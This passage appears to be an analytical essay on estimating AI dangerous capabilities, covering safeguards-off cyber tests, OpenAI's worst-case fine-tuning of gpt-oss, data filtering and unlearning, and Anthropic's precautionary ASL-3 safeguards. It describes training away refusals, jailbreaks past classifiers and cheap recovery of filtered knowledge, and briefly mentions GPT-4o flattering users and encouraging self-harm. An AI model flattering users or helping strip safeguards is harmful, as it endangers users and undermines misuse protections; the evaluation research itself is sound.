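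Neither trial sets an upper limit on the danger. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". They tested mid-2025 models and novices with about eight weeks of practice. A trained biologist or a later model could get a different result with the same safeguards.

### Testing with the safeguards off

For its tests of computer hacking, the AI Security Institute can obtain versions of models without their usual safeguards and test them directly. In December 2026 it reported on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had taken five months to build. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route for an attack.

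OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, but it was slower and cost more. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Because the safeguards were off, the failures are informative too. If GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the test with its public safeguards, its score of zero might have meant only that it refused to attack a network. With the safeguards off, refusal is a much less likely explanation, and the result resembles the helpful-only failure in the worked example. This is evidence that the model could not solve the test with the tools and time it had, although better tools might have changed that.

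The Jakarta Post quotes the institute's advice to read its results on the two Astra models as "a floor, not a ceiling". During the tests, the models carried out original and experimental security research without human help, which the institute had not seen before. This led it to believe that their capabilities probably exceed what it has shown. The scores also support this reading, because a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 has reached the top of the scale, and the test cannot show how much harder a network it could have broken into.

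The floor applies to what the models can do against a network like this one. As The Jakarta Post notes, the simulation had no human defenders. A real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and shut it out, so a perfect score here does not mean the models would succeed as often against an alert target. The test could understate the models' skill and still overstate their chance of success in a defended network.

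The results also don't show how much harm to expect from the models that customers use. Engadget points out that the public versions have guardrails against cyberattacks that the tested versions lacked. A success like this is a strong reason to put both Astra models in the dangerous capability row of Bowen and colleagues' four-way table, but choosing between the columns requires attacking the public versions' safeguards to see how long they hold.

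## gpt-oss: testing a model whose safeguards can be removed

When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it. A result in the refusing column of Bowen and colleagues' four-way table is then little reassurance, because users can train the refusals away. The developer has to ask what the model could do without safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to answer this question by making a version of the model that was as dangerous as possible.

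### What is left when safeguards can be stripped

Classifiers and monitoring protect an open-weight model only if whoever runs it chooses to use them. Refusal training is part of the model itself, but users can remove it with further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. It reports that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

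Most users will not remove a model's safeguards themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many lack the skill or the incentive, and treats highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The residual risk of an open-weight model is therefore probably close to the risk of the same model without safeguards, even for unskilled attackers, though perhaps after a delay.

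In the formula from the first section, this amounts to setting *s*, the probability that the safeguards work, to zero. The argument for safety then depends entirely on the estimate of capability. The chance of harm in the first period becomes *c* × *q*. With even odds on capability and *q* at 0.6, that is 0.30, twice what it was when the safeguards had an even chance of working.

A period without observed harm would also be stronger evidence than before. If observers noticed all harm, it would lower belief in capability to 0.29, as in the first section. But the developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, and if observers connect only half of the harm with the model, belief falls only to 0.41.

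Waiting for the record is also risky, because the developer cannot take the model back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

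### Making gpt-oss as harmful as possible

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes on 5 August 2025 and did its worst-case tests on the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains why OpenAI's researchers thought the usual tests were inadequate. Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would use a modified version.

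So they trained gpt-oss further in two ways. One version was trained to stop refusing requests, and it then refused almost none, with no loss of general ability. Others were also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, using practice material and tools such as a web browser. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

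They compared the results with three kinds of baseline:

- Human experts, where scores were available.
- OpenAI's own o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
- Three open-weight models that attackers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

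In biology, the extra training raised gpt-oss's score on long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat from zero to above the experts' approximate score of 20%. The released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so anyone who had tested only that model would have mistaken a refusal for an inability. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, however, the trained model stayed below the experts, even though the researchers had built practice material for that skill.

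| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that researchers rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |

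On four further biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded at all without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast with biology partly to refusals. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. It failed them for more general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too early.

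### The case for release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that attackers could not train the model up to the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even with OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI also thought the release was unlikely to significantly advance what open models can do in biology, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

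The second answer is about *marginal* risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from what attackers can already obtain. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once an open model is released. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability and that the marginal risk was small.

### Is a developer's best effort an upper bound?

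The conclusion about the High threshold is reliable only if the attempt to reach it was strong enough, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have been. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, including no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

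The researchers do have evidence that the obvious improvements would not have changed the results much. Letting the model answer the biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not help. In hacking, none of the alternative methods they tried added more than four percentage points. Retrying could work in principle, but they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones, and that many attempts would be hard to hide on a live system.

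METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods before release. It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR classed six of the 17 as urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of these and partly addressed the sixth. One recommendation was to report refusals before and after the training, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability. The review makes the experiment more credible, but OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI approval of METR's published account. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

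The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Such attackers arguably have less need of gpt-oss, since someone who can build a comparable model gains little from a free one. But METR gives the example of a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result, giving its improvements to people who could not have made them.

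Another weakness is that OpenAI did not disclose its internal thresholds for High capability in biology, though it told METR that it had set them in advance. The comparison with o3 helps only if OpenAI was right to judge o3 below High, and this seems to have been a close call. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, missing it only on the test on errors in protocols. It also fell short of the experts on the new troubleshooting test. If OpenAI misjudged o3, it may have misjudged gpt-oss in the same way.

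On balance, the study is strong evidence about what a capable team could have done with gpt-oss in the months after release. A developer's best effort gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, but that bound is much closer to the model's maximum capability than the result of an ordinary test. The study is weaker evidence about later years, because training methods, tools and data improve while the published model stays the same.

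### A baseline that rises

Comparison with existing open models has a different problem, which is that small increases can add up. Suppose developers allow any release that scores no more than three points above the best open model. Ten releases could then raise the best open score by 30 points, although each of them passed. Tse and colleagues warn of this. Wallace and colleagues make the same point about their own method, and say that developers should also consider absolute risk so that a series of modest releases does not push open models past the High threshold.

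The argument for judging the release of gpt-oss by its marginal risk is that withholding the model protects nobody if attackers can already download something equally useful. The comparison was also cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same harmful training. They therefore probably understated what attackers could already get and overstated what gpt-oss would add.

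Both points seem right, but neither answers the objection about a series of releases. To answer it, a developer needs a limit that stays the same when competitors release new models. OpenAI did apply one, the High threshold, so the objection about a rising baseline is less serious for gpt-oss than for a release justified only by comparison with other models. But OpenAI has not published that limit, so outsiders cannot check it.

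### Hiding a capability and removing it

Refusal training mostly hides a capability, so an attacker only has to change the model's behaviour to recover it. If a developer instead prevents the model from learning the dangerous material, an attacker has to find that material and train the model on it. The two models could respond identically to a dangerous request, so it is hard to tell from outside which kind of safeguard a model has.

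In an appendix, Bowen and colleagues use figures for the Llama 3 models mentioned in the previous section to show how refusals can hide what a model is able to do. They trained five of these models to stop refusing, then repeated both the 39 dangerous chemistry requests and the milder multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Refusal of dangerous requests, before and after | Correct multiple-choice answers, before and after |
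|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 74% → 8% | 22% → 23% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 84% → 3% | 28% → 29% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80% → 8% | 54% → 52% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 46% → 8% | 64% → 64% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 64% → 21% | 66% → 66% |

Refusals fell sharply, while multiple-choice accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. The two smallest models' scores are uninformative because they were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, but the other three models clearly retained their knowledge. Accuracy on the written answers to the dangerous requests was less consistent, falling in three models, rising in one and staying the same in the other. Bowen and colleagues don't put much trust in these figures, because the automated grader sometimes marked more of a model's answers correct than its refusal rate allowed.

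### Deep Ignorance

In the best-known attempt at removal, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first filtered out text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A more selective version, used in the final phase, applied a classifier to the flagged documents to select which ones to drop. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

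The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions that were harmless in themselves but covered biology relevant to weapons. Many could be answered without knowing the biology, and always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss of general ability.

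They then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps of this. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it was enough to undo circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

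The filtered models had no such resistance to knowledge supplied from outside. When the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, they answered well, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. Circuit breaking did help against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model. This is a fair point about single facts, but less so about work that requires combining many documents.

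The results are also limited because the models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and multiple-choice questions are a rough proxy for dangerous skill. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, because an attacker who can manage 100 could continue for little extra cost. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. The dataset used in the attack and its test questions cost their makers over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

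### Later tests of removal

Filtering does not always have a visible effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss and o4-mini, which did not have the same reduction, had similar scores in biology. This comparison tests only the halving, not the filter for hazardous text. Still, knowing that a developer filtered its data is not enough to lower an estimate of a model's capability. Casper and colleagues interpret the research so far as showing that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where harmful and protective skills overlap.

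The most pessimistic recent result concerns specialised biology models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, either with or without those from viruses. Filtering worked, especially in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences. Even the largest matched its unfiltered counterpart after $47 to $79 of computing.

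Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. This may be too low, because O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted the 10,000 steps. But even several times $100 would deter few serious attackers, so the protection depends almost entirely on how hard the data is to get. The data for the protein models was not hard to get, since the researchers took the sequences from an existing database.

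An attacker may not even need to retrain the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered its training data to remove viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The paper found that Evo 2's internal representations could still be used to predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as those of a model trained on unfiltered data.

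The alternative is *unlearning*, which tries to erase a capability the model has already acquired. So far it has held up poorly against further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that filtering is more than ten times as resistant as methods applied after training, and calls for more robust unlearning. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) sets a stricter goal than most earlier work: later training on fresh data should not be able to give the released model the forbidden capability.

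### When removal should change beliefs

Suppose a developer says that it has removed a dangerous capability, and an observer thinks there is a 70% chance (an illustrative figure) that a certain kind of attacker could get it back. The model now fails an ordinary test, but it would have failed whether or not the attacker could recover the capability, so the result should not change the observer's estimate. How much a failed recovery attempt should change it depends on how likely the attempt was to fail even if the attacker could get the capability back.

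| What the observer learns | Belief that the attacker could obtain the capability |
|---|---|
| The developer applied a removal method | 0.70 |
| The model fails an ordinary test | 0.70 |
| A light recovery attempt fails (it would miss a recoverable capability 80% of the time) | 0.65 |
| A serious recovery attempt fails (it would miss one 10% of the time) | 0.19 |

So removing dangerous knowledge from a model should greatly lower the estimate of its capability only if the removal survives serious attempts to restore the capability. Those attempts should include both retraining the model and supplying the missing knowledge from outside, and the result applies only to attackers with resources and data similar to the testers'. Tse and colleagues add that the usual tests of such defences can make them look more durable than they are.

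The rule is stricter for open models than for closed ones. Filtering probably did remove capabilities from the protein models, and a user who could only send them requests could not have restored those capabilities. Someone with the weights could do so for less than $80. The same filtering could therefore substantially lower the risk from a closed model but barely lower the risk from an open one.

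The argument for releasing gpt-oss is hard to reuse because it rested on OpenAI's judgment that even the worst version of the model fell short of High capability. But in July 2025 OpenAI had already begun treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that lag held, open models would have reached a similar level by the middle of 2026, and their developers could no longer justify a release by a lack of capability. Wallace and colleagues also expected this, and wrote that continuing to release models safely would probably require new approaches.

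Tse and colleagues, of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, propose that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one. They also recommend releasing models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A staged release gives a developer time to find dangerous capabilities while it can still withhold the weights, but adds no protection once the weights are public.

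## Claude Opus 4: safeguards adopted because danger could not be ruled out

Users of gpt-oss could strip out its safeguards, so OpenAI's case for releasing it had to rest on capability alone. When tests are unclear, a developer that keeps its model behind an interface can instead add strong safeguards and release it, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The safeguards made the model harder to misuse, but they also gave outsiders a reason to think its capabilities were more dangerous, since Anthropic had seen the test results and thought the safeguards might be necessary.

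### What Anthropic decided

At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft of the weights. ASL-3 required stronger measures against misuse and theft. A model reached the capability threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

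Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 met this threshold. But Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the relevant tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. It applied the standard as a precaution, continued its evaluation, and reserved the right to withdraw the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. It also ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model tested at the same time.

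Anthropic explained in its announcement that the higher standard applies when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Because doubt alone can trigger the standard, a developer that follows such a rule will sometimes put strong safeguards on a harmless model.

### The test results

Most of Anthropic's tests were "rule-out" tests. If a model does badly on one, the company concludes that it lacks the capability, but a good result leaves the question open. "Rule-in" tests, which could establish that a model is dangerous, are harder to run and usually need human participants. In its system card for the two Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported these results in biology:

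| Test | Level of concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score without the model; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times (Sonnet 3.7: 1.53) |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, but so was Sonnet 3.7 |
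| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on at least 27 | Beat them on 17 (Sonnet 3.7: 18) |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening | A workable design that several screening methods miss | Never achieved both |
| Four sets of laboratory biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |

In the planning trial, participants in groups of eight to ten each had up to two days to write a detailed plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the capability. That seems right because the groups were small, and the ratio would have been 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5%. However, every participant's plan contained at least one critical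 failure.

Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model for three days. They found substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. The virology tasks produced the most worrying score. On the first of these tasks, the released models did better than their helpful-only versions, so removing refusals does not always reveal a model's best performance.

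These results are better evidence that Opus 4 had improved than that it was dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the tests in use for the research organisation Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, and concluded that they did not strongly show that language models could help amateurs make bioweapons. They also found Anthropic's thresholds hard to interpret, because five times a baseline of 25% would be a score of 125% and Anthropic had not published the scale's maximum. They still thought the precaution was largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

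### What the safeguards covered

The main addition was a set of classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. Slower, more accurate classifiers look for misuse afterward. Anthropic also paid up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, hired firms to watch black markets for them, and planned to fix most within 1 to 10 days. To protect the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out files as large as the weights.

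Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the expected attacker as a non-expert who needs detailed help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. Such a person would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic expected one to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Part of its evidence was a public challenge in which 339 people got past earlier classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got past them on all eight, taking an average of 50 hours. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers it deployed might be less robust, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests.

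The company acknowledged gaps in the safeguards. It expected them to protect less well against attackers who need only a little help, and against approaches to making weapons that it had not studied. It did not aim to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, or jailbreaks that work only on particular questions. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, so protection against requests about other weapons still came mainly from the older safeguards.

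### Safeguards as a sign of capability

Developers tend to add strong safeguards when they suspect danger, so an outsider who learns of the safeguards should become more confident that the model has dangerous capabilities. The size of that increase depends on how selective the developer is about adding them.

Suppose an observer puts the probability that a new model has a dangerous capability at 0.3. Suppose also that the developer adopts strong safeguards for 80% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones. All these numbers are illustrative. Out of 100 such models, 30 are capable, and 24 of those get strong safeguards. Of the 70 incapable models, 14 get them. So 24 of the 38 models with strong safeguards are capable:

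P(capable | safeguards adopted) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The announcement has more than doubled the observer's belief that the model is capable, before anyone has published a test result. If the developer instead tests the model and decides against strong safeguards, that belief falls to 6 in 62, or 0.10.

A period without incidents would do little to reverse the increase if the safeguards were effective. If they prevent 90% of misuse, and *q* is again 0.6, belief in capability would still be about 0.62 after such a period.

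### The break-even effectiveness

The announcement raises the estimate of capability, but the safeguards prevent some misuse. Whether the estimate of misuse risk should rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

Let *H* be the expected harm from a capable model without strong safeguards, and let *e* be the effectiveness of the safeguards. An incapable model adds no harm. For an unprotected model of unknown capability, the expected harm is P(capable) × *H*. Once the observer knows that the developer has adopted the safeguards, it is P(capable | safeguards adopted) × (1 − *e*) × *H*. The two are equal when

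***e* = 1 − P(capable) / P(capable | safeguards adopted)**

In the example this is 1 − 0.300/0.632, or about 0.53. If the safeguards prevent less than 53% of misuse, the observer should expect *more* harm from this protected model than from an unprotected model they knew nothing about.

| What the observer knows | Belief that the model is capable | Expected harm, as a share of *H* |
|---|---|---|
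| No strong safeguards, and no information about why | 0.30 | 30% |
| Strong safeguards that prevent 30% of misuse | 0.63 | 44% |
| Strong safeguards that prevent 53% | 0.63 | 30% |
| Strong safeguards that prevent 90% | 0.63 | 6% |
| The developer tested the model and decided against strong safeguards | 0.10 | 10% |

The safeguards reduce the risk from the model, whatever its capabilities. The risk estimate still rises in the second row because the observer had been underestimating what the model can do, and the safeguards are too weak to make up the difference.

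An observer unsure of the safeguards' effectiveness can use its average over the possibilities, provided that effectiveness does not depend on capability. If 90% and 20% are equally likely, the average is 55%, just above break-even. If the model already had ordinary safeguards, as Opus 4 did under ASL-2, *e* is the share of the remaining misuse that the new safeguards prevent.

The break-even point cannot exceed 1 − P(capable), because it equals (1 − P(capable)) × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the rate at which the developer adopts strong safeguards for incapable models divided by the rate for capable ones. Here *r* is 0.25, so the break-even point is 0.7 × 0.75, or about 0.53. If the developer never protected incapable models, *r* would be zero and the break-even point would be 0.70. Safeguards that prevent more than 70% of misuse are therefore always good news to this observer. For somebody who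 thought the model 90% likely to be capable, the limit is only 0.10, because the announcement can raise their estimate by at most 10 percentage points.

Safeguards work better against some attackers than others, so announcing them can lower the estimate of some risks and raise the estimate of others. If Anthropic's expectations about jailbreaks were roughly right, the safeguards on Opus 4 may well have exceeded the break-even point for a novice who needed weeks of help with a biological weapon. They may have fallen below it for someone who needed a single answer or wanted a chemical weapon. The announcement was also a weaker signal about chemical weapons, because Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and a model's skill in biology is only a rough guide to its skill in chemistry.

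### Confounding by indication

Epidemiologists call a version of this problem *confounding by indication*. Doctors give a treatment mostly to patients who seem to need it, so treated patients often do worse than untreated ones even when the treatment works.

Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 patients are severely ill. Without treatment, 20% of them would die, compared with 2% of the other 700. A drug halves each patient's risk, and doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. About 25 of the 380 treated patients die, or 6.7%, compared with about 23 of the 620 untreated patients, or 3.7%. Someone who compared only these rates would conclude that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death.

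A researcher can correct for this by comparing patients who are equally ill. Among the severe cases, 10% of treated patients die, compared with 20% of untreated patients. The correction fails if the doctors noticed something that is missing from the records, so medical researchers prefer to assign treatments at random.

Developers put strong safeguards on the models they fear, so if those models turn up in more incidents than others, that is poor evidence that the safeguards fail. A fair comparison would use models with similar test results or, better, the same model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic now sells something close to that second pair. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards are not evidence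 that Fable 5.1 is more capable, because the underlying model is the same. Comparing misuse of the two forms would still be difficult if they have different kinds of customers.

Confounding by indication makes it harder to measure a treatment's effect, but the same pattern helps in estimating how ill a patient is. Someone who learns that a stranger is receiving chemotherapy, for example, can reasonably infer that the stranger has cancer. The break-even formula depends on this kind of inference, from a treatment to the illness that prompted it.

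### When the signal weakens

Safeguards are evidence of capability only if the developer is more likely to adopt them for capable models. Suppose it adopts strong safeguards for 95% of capable models and 85% of the others, because it now does so for nearly everything it releases. Learning of the safeguards then raises the probability that the model is capable only from 0.30 to 0.32. The break-even effectiveness drops to 0.07, so almost any working safeguard would lower the estimate of risk.

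Something like this may have been true of Opus 4 itself. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary, so that they would be ready before they were needed and it could start improving them through use. An outsider who knew of this plan should have learned little about Opus 4 when Anthropic activated ASL-3, since it would probably have done so anyway. The outsider could learn more from the decision on Sonnet 4, because the same company, with the same reputation to protect, left the stronger safeguards off a model that had performed worse.

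A developer's concern for its reputation can make its safeguards a misleading sign of how dangerous a model is. If customers and regulators admire strong safeguards, a developer has a reason to put them on harmless models too. Anthropic hoped for some such competition when it wrote its policy, and Anthropic (2026) notes in its announcement of version 3.0 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But if the public treats strong safeguards as an admission of danger, a developer has a reason to leave them off. Outsiders who publicize the inference in the worked example too widely could therefore discourage the precautions they want.

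Legal requirements weaken the signal for the same reason routine does. If the law requires a safeguard for every large model, its use is no evidence about any particular one. The laws Anthropic mentions, in California, New York and the European Union, have begun to require only that developers of the most advanced models create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A published framework is therefore weak evidence of anything, but a developer's decision that a particular model needs more protection can still be informative.

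Anthropic's decision to adopt the safeguards is also weaker evidence for people who have already seen the test results. If Anthropic based the decision entirely on results that an outsider has read, it gives that outsider no further evidence about capability. Anthropic published many of its results for Opus 4 but withheld some that it considered sensitive. It gave its complete assessment to its outside testing partners, so they could learn almost nothing from the decision. The public could still infer a little about the withheld results.

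The absence of strong safeguards is reassuring only if the developer tested for danger first. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they had tested their models for biological risk. A developer that never tests will leave capable and incapable models equally unprotected. The observer's probability that such a developer's model is dangerously capable should therefore stay at 0.30 and not fall to 0.10, so the observer should expect three times as much harm from it as from a model that a careful developer had tested and judged safe.

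### The dispute over precaution

Strong safeguards are worth adopting before the evidence is clear if the harm they are expected to prevent outweighs the added computing and the legitimate requests they block. If the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is 0.3 and the safeguards prevent half of misuse, the expected benefit is 15% of *H*, which is very large if *H* includes the possibility of a pandemic. Anthropic described the added computing as moderate, and reported in 2026 that it had been able to apply ASL-3 at reasonable cost.

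Anthropic noted in 2025 that its evaluations take longer as models get closer to a threshold. A developer that waited to establish whether a model was dangerous before strengthening its safeguards would therefore have to delay the release or release the model with less protection. Adding the safeguards as a precaution is clearly better than releasing the model with less protection. It is harder to say whether precaution is better than delay, since an unreleased model needs protection only against theft and insiders.

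The objection is that precaution can remove the pressure to find out whether the model is dangerous. Once the stronger safeguards are in place, the developer would not have to do anything new if a study showed that the model had dangerous capabilities, and could at most relax the safeguards if it showed otherwise. An expensive study is then worth little to the company, but it may be worth a great deal to others, such as a government deciding whether to require safeguards of every developer, or anyone planning in case someone steals a copy of the model.

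Later events give this objection some support. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* still described the protections on the Opus 4 models as precautionary. Anthropic had tried to learn more. Its 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people showed no benefit from using Claude, but it could hardly have shown one, because everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, including participants who had only the internet. The company also supported the much larger laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which Opus 4 was one of the models available to novices.

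By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its models were in a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic conceded that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

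This is the most serious drawback of precaution, and Anthropic has described it candidly. But there is no evidence in the record that Anthropic stopped looking for an answer, and a less cautious policy would probably not have produced one sooner, since the tests would have been just as slow. The stronger criticism is of how Anthropic makes these decisions. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3, but thought that the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

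One proposed fix is to decide in advance how to respond to partial evidence. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a series of warning levels below the main threshold, each with its own trigger. A developer would then have less room to reason its way to a convenient conclusion after seeing the results. If the developer had to add a safeguard whenever a model reached a published warning level, outsiders could also tell from the safeguard roughly how strong the evidence was, without guessing how cautious the company is.

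### Later decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and added the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. Two developers with different tests had now both protected a model before they were sure it needed protection. This made it more plausible that leading models in general were approaching the danger level, but it was weaker evidence than two independent measurements would have been, because the companies could watch each other and had similar policies.

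OpenAI moved from doubt to a definite finding about GPT-6 Astra within weeks. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the preliminary evidence about Astra, together with an incident involving the company Hugging Face, made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment during training.

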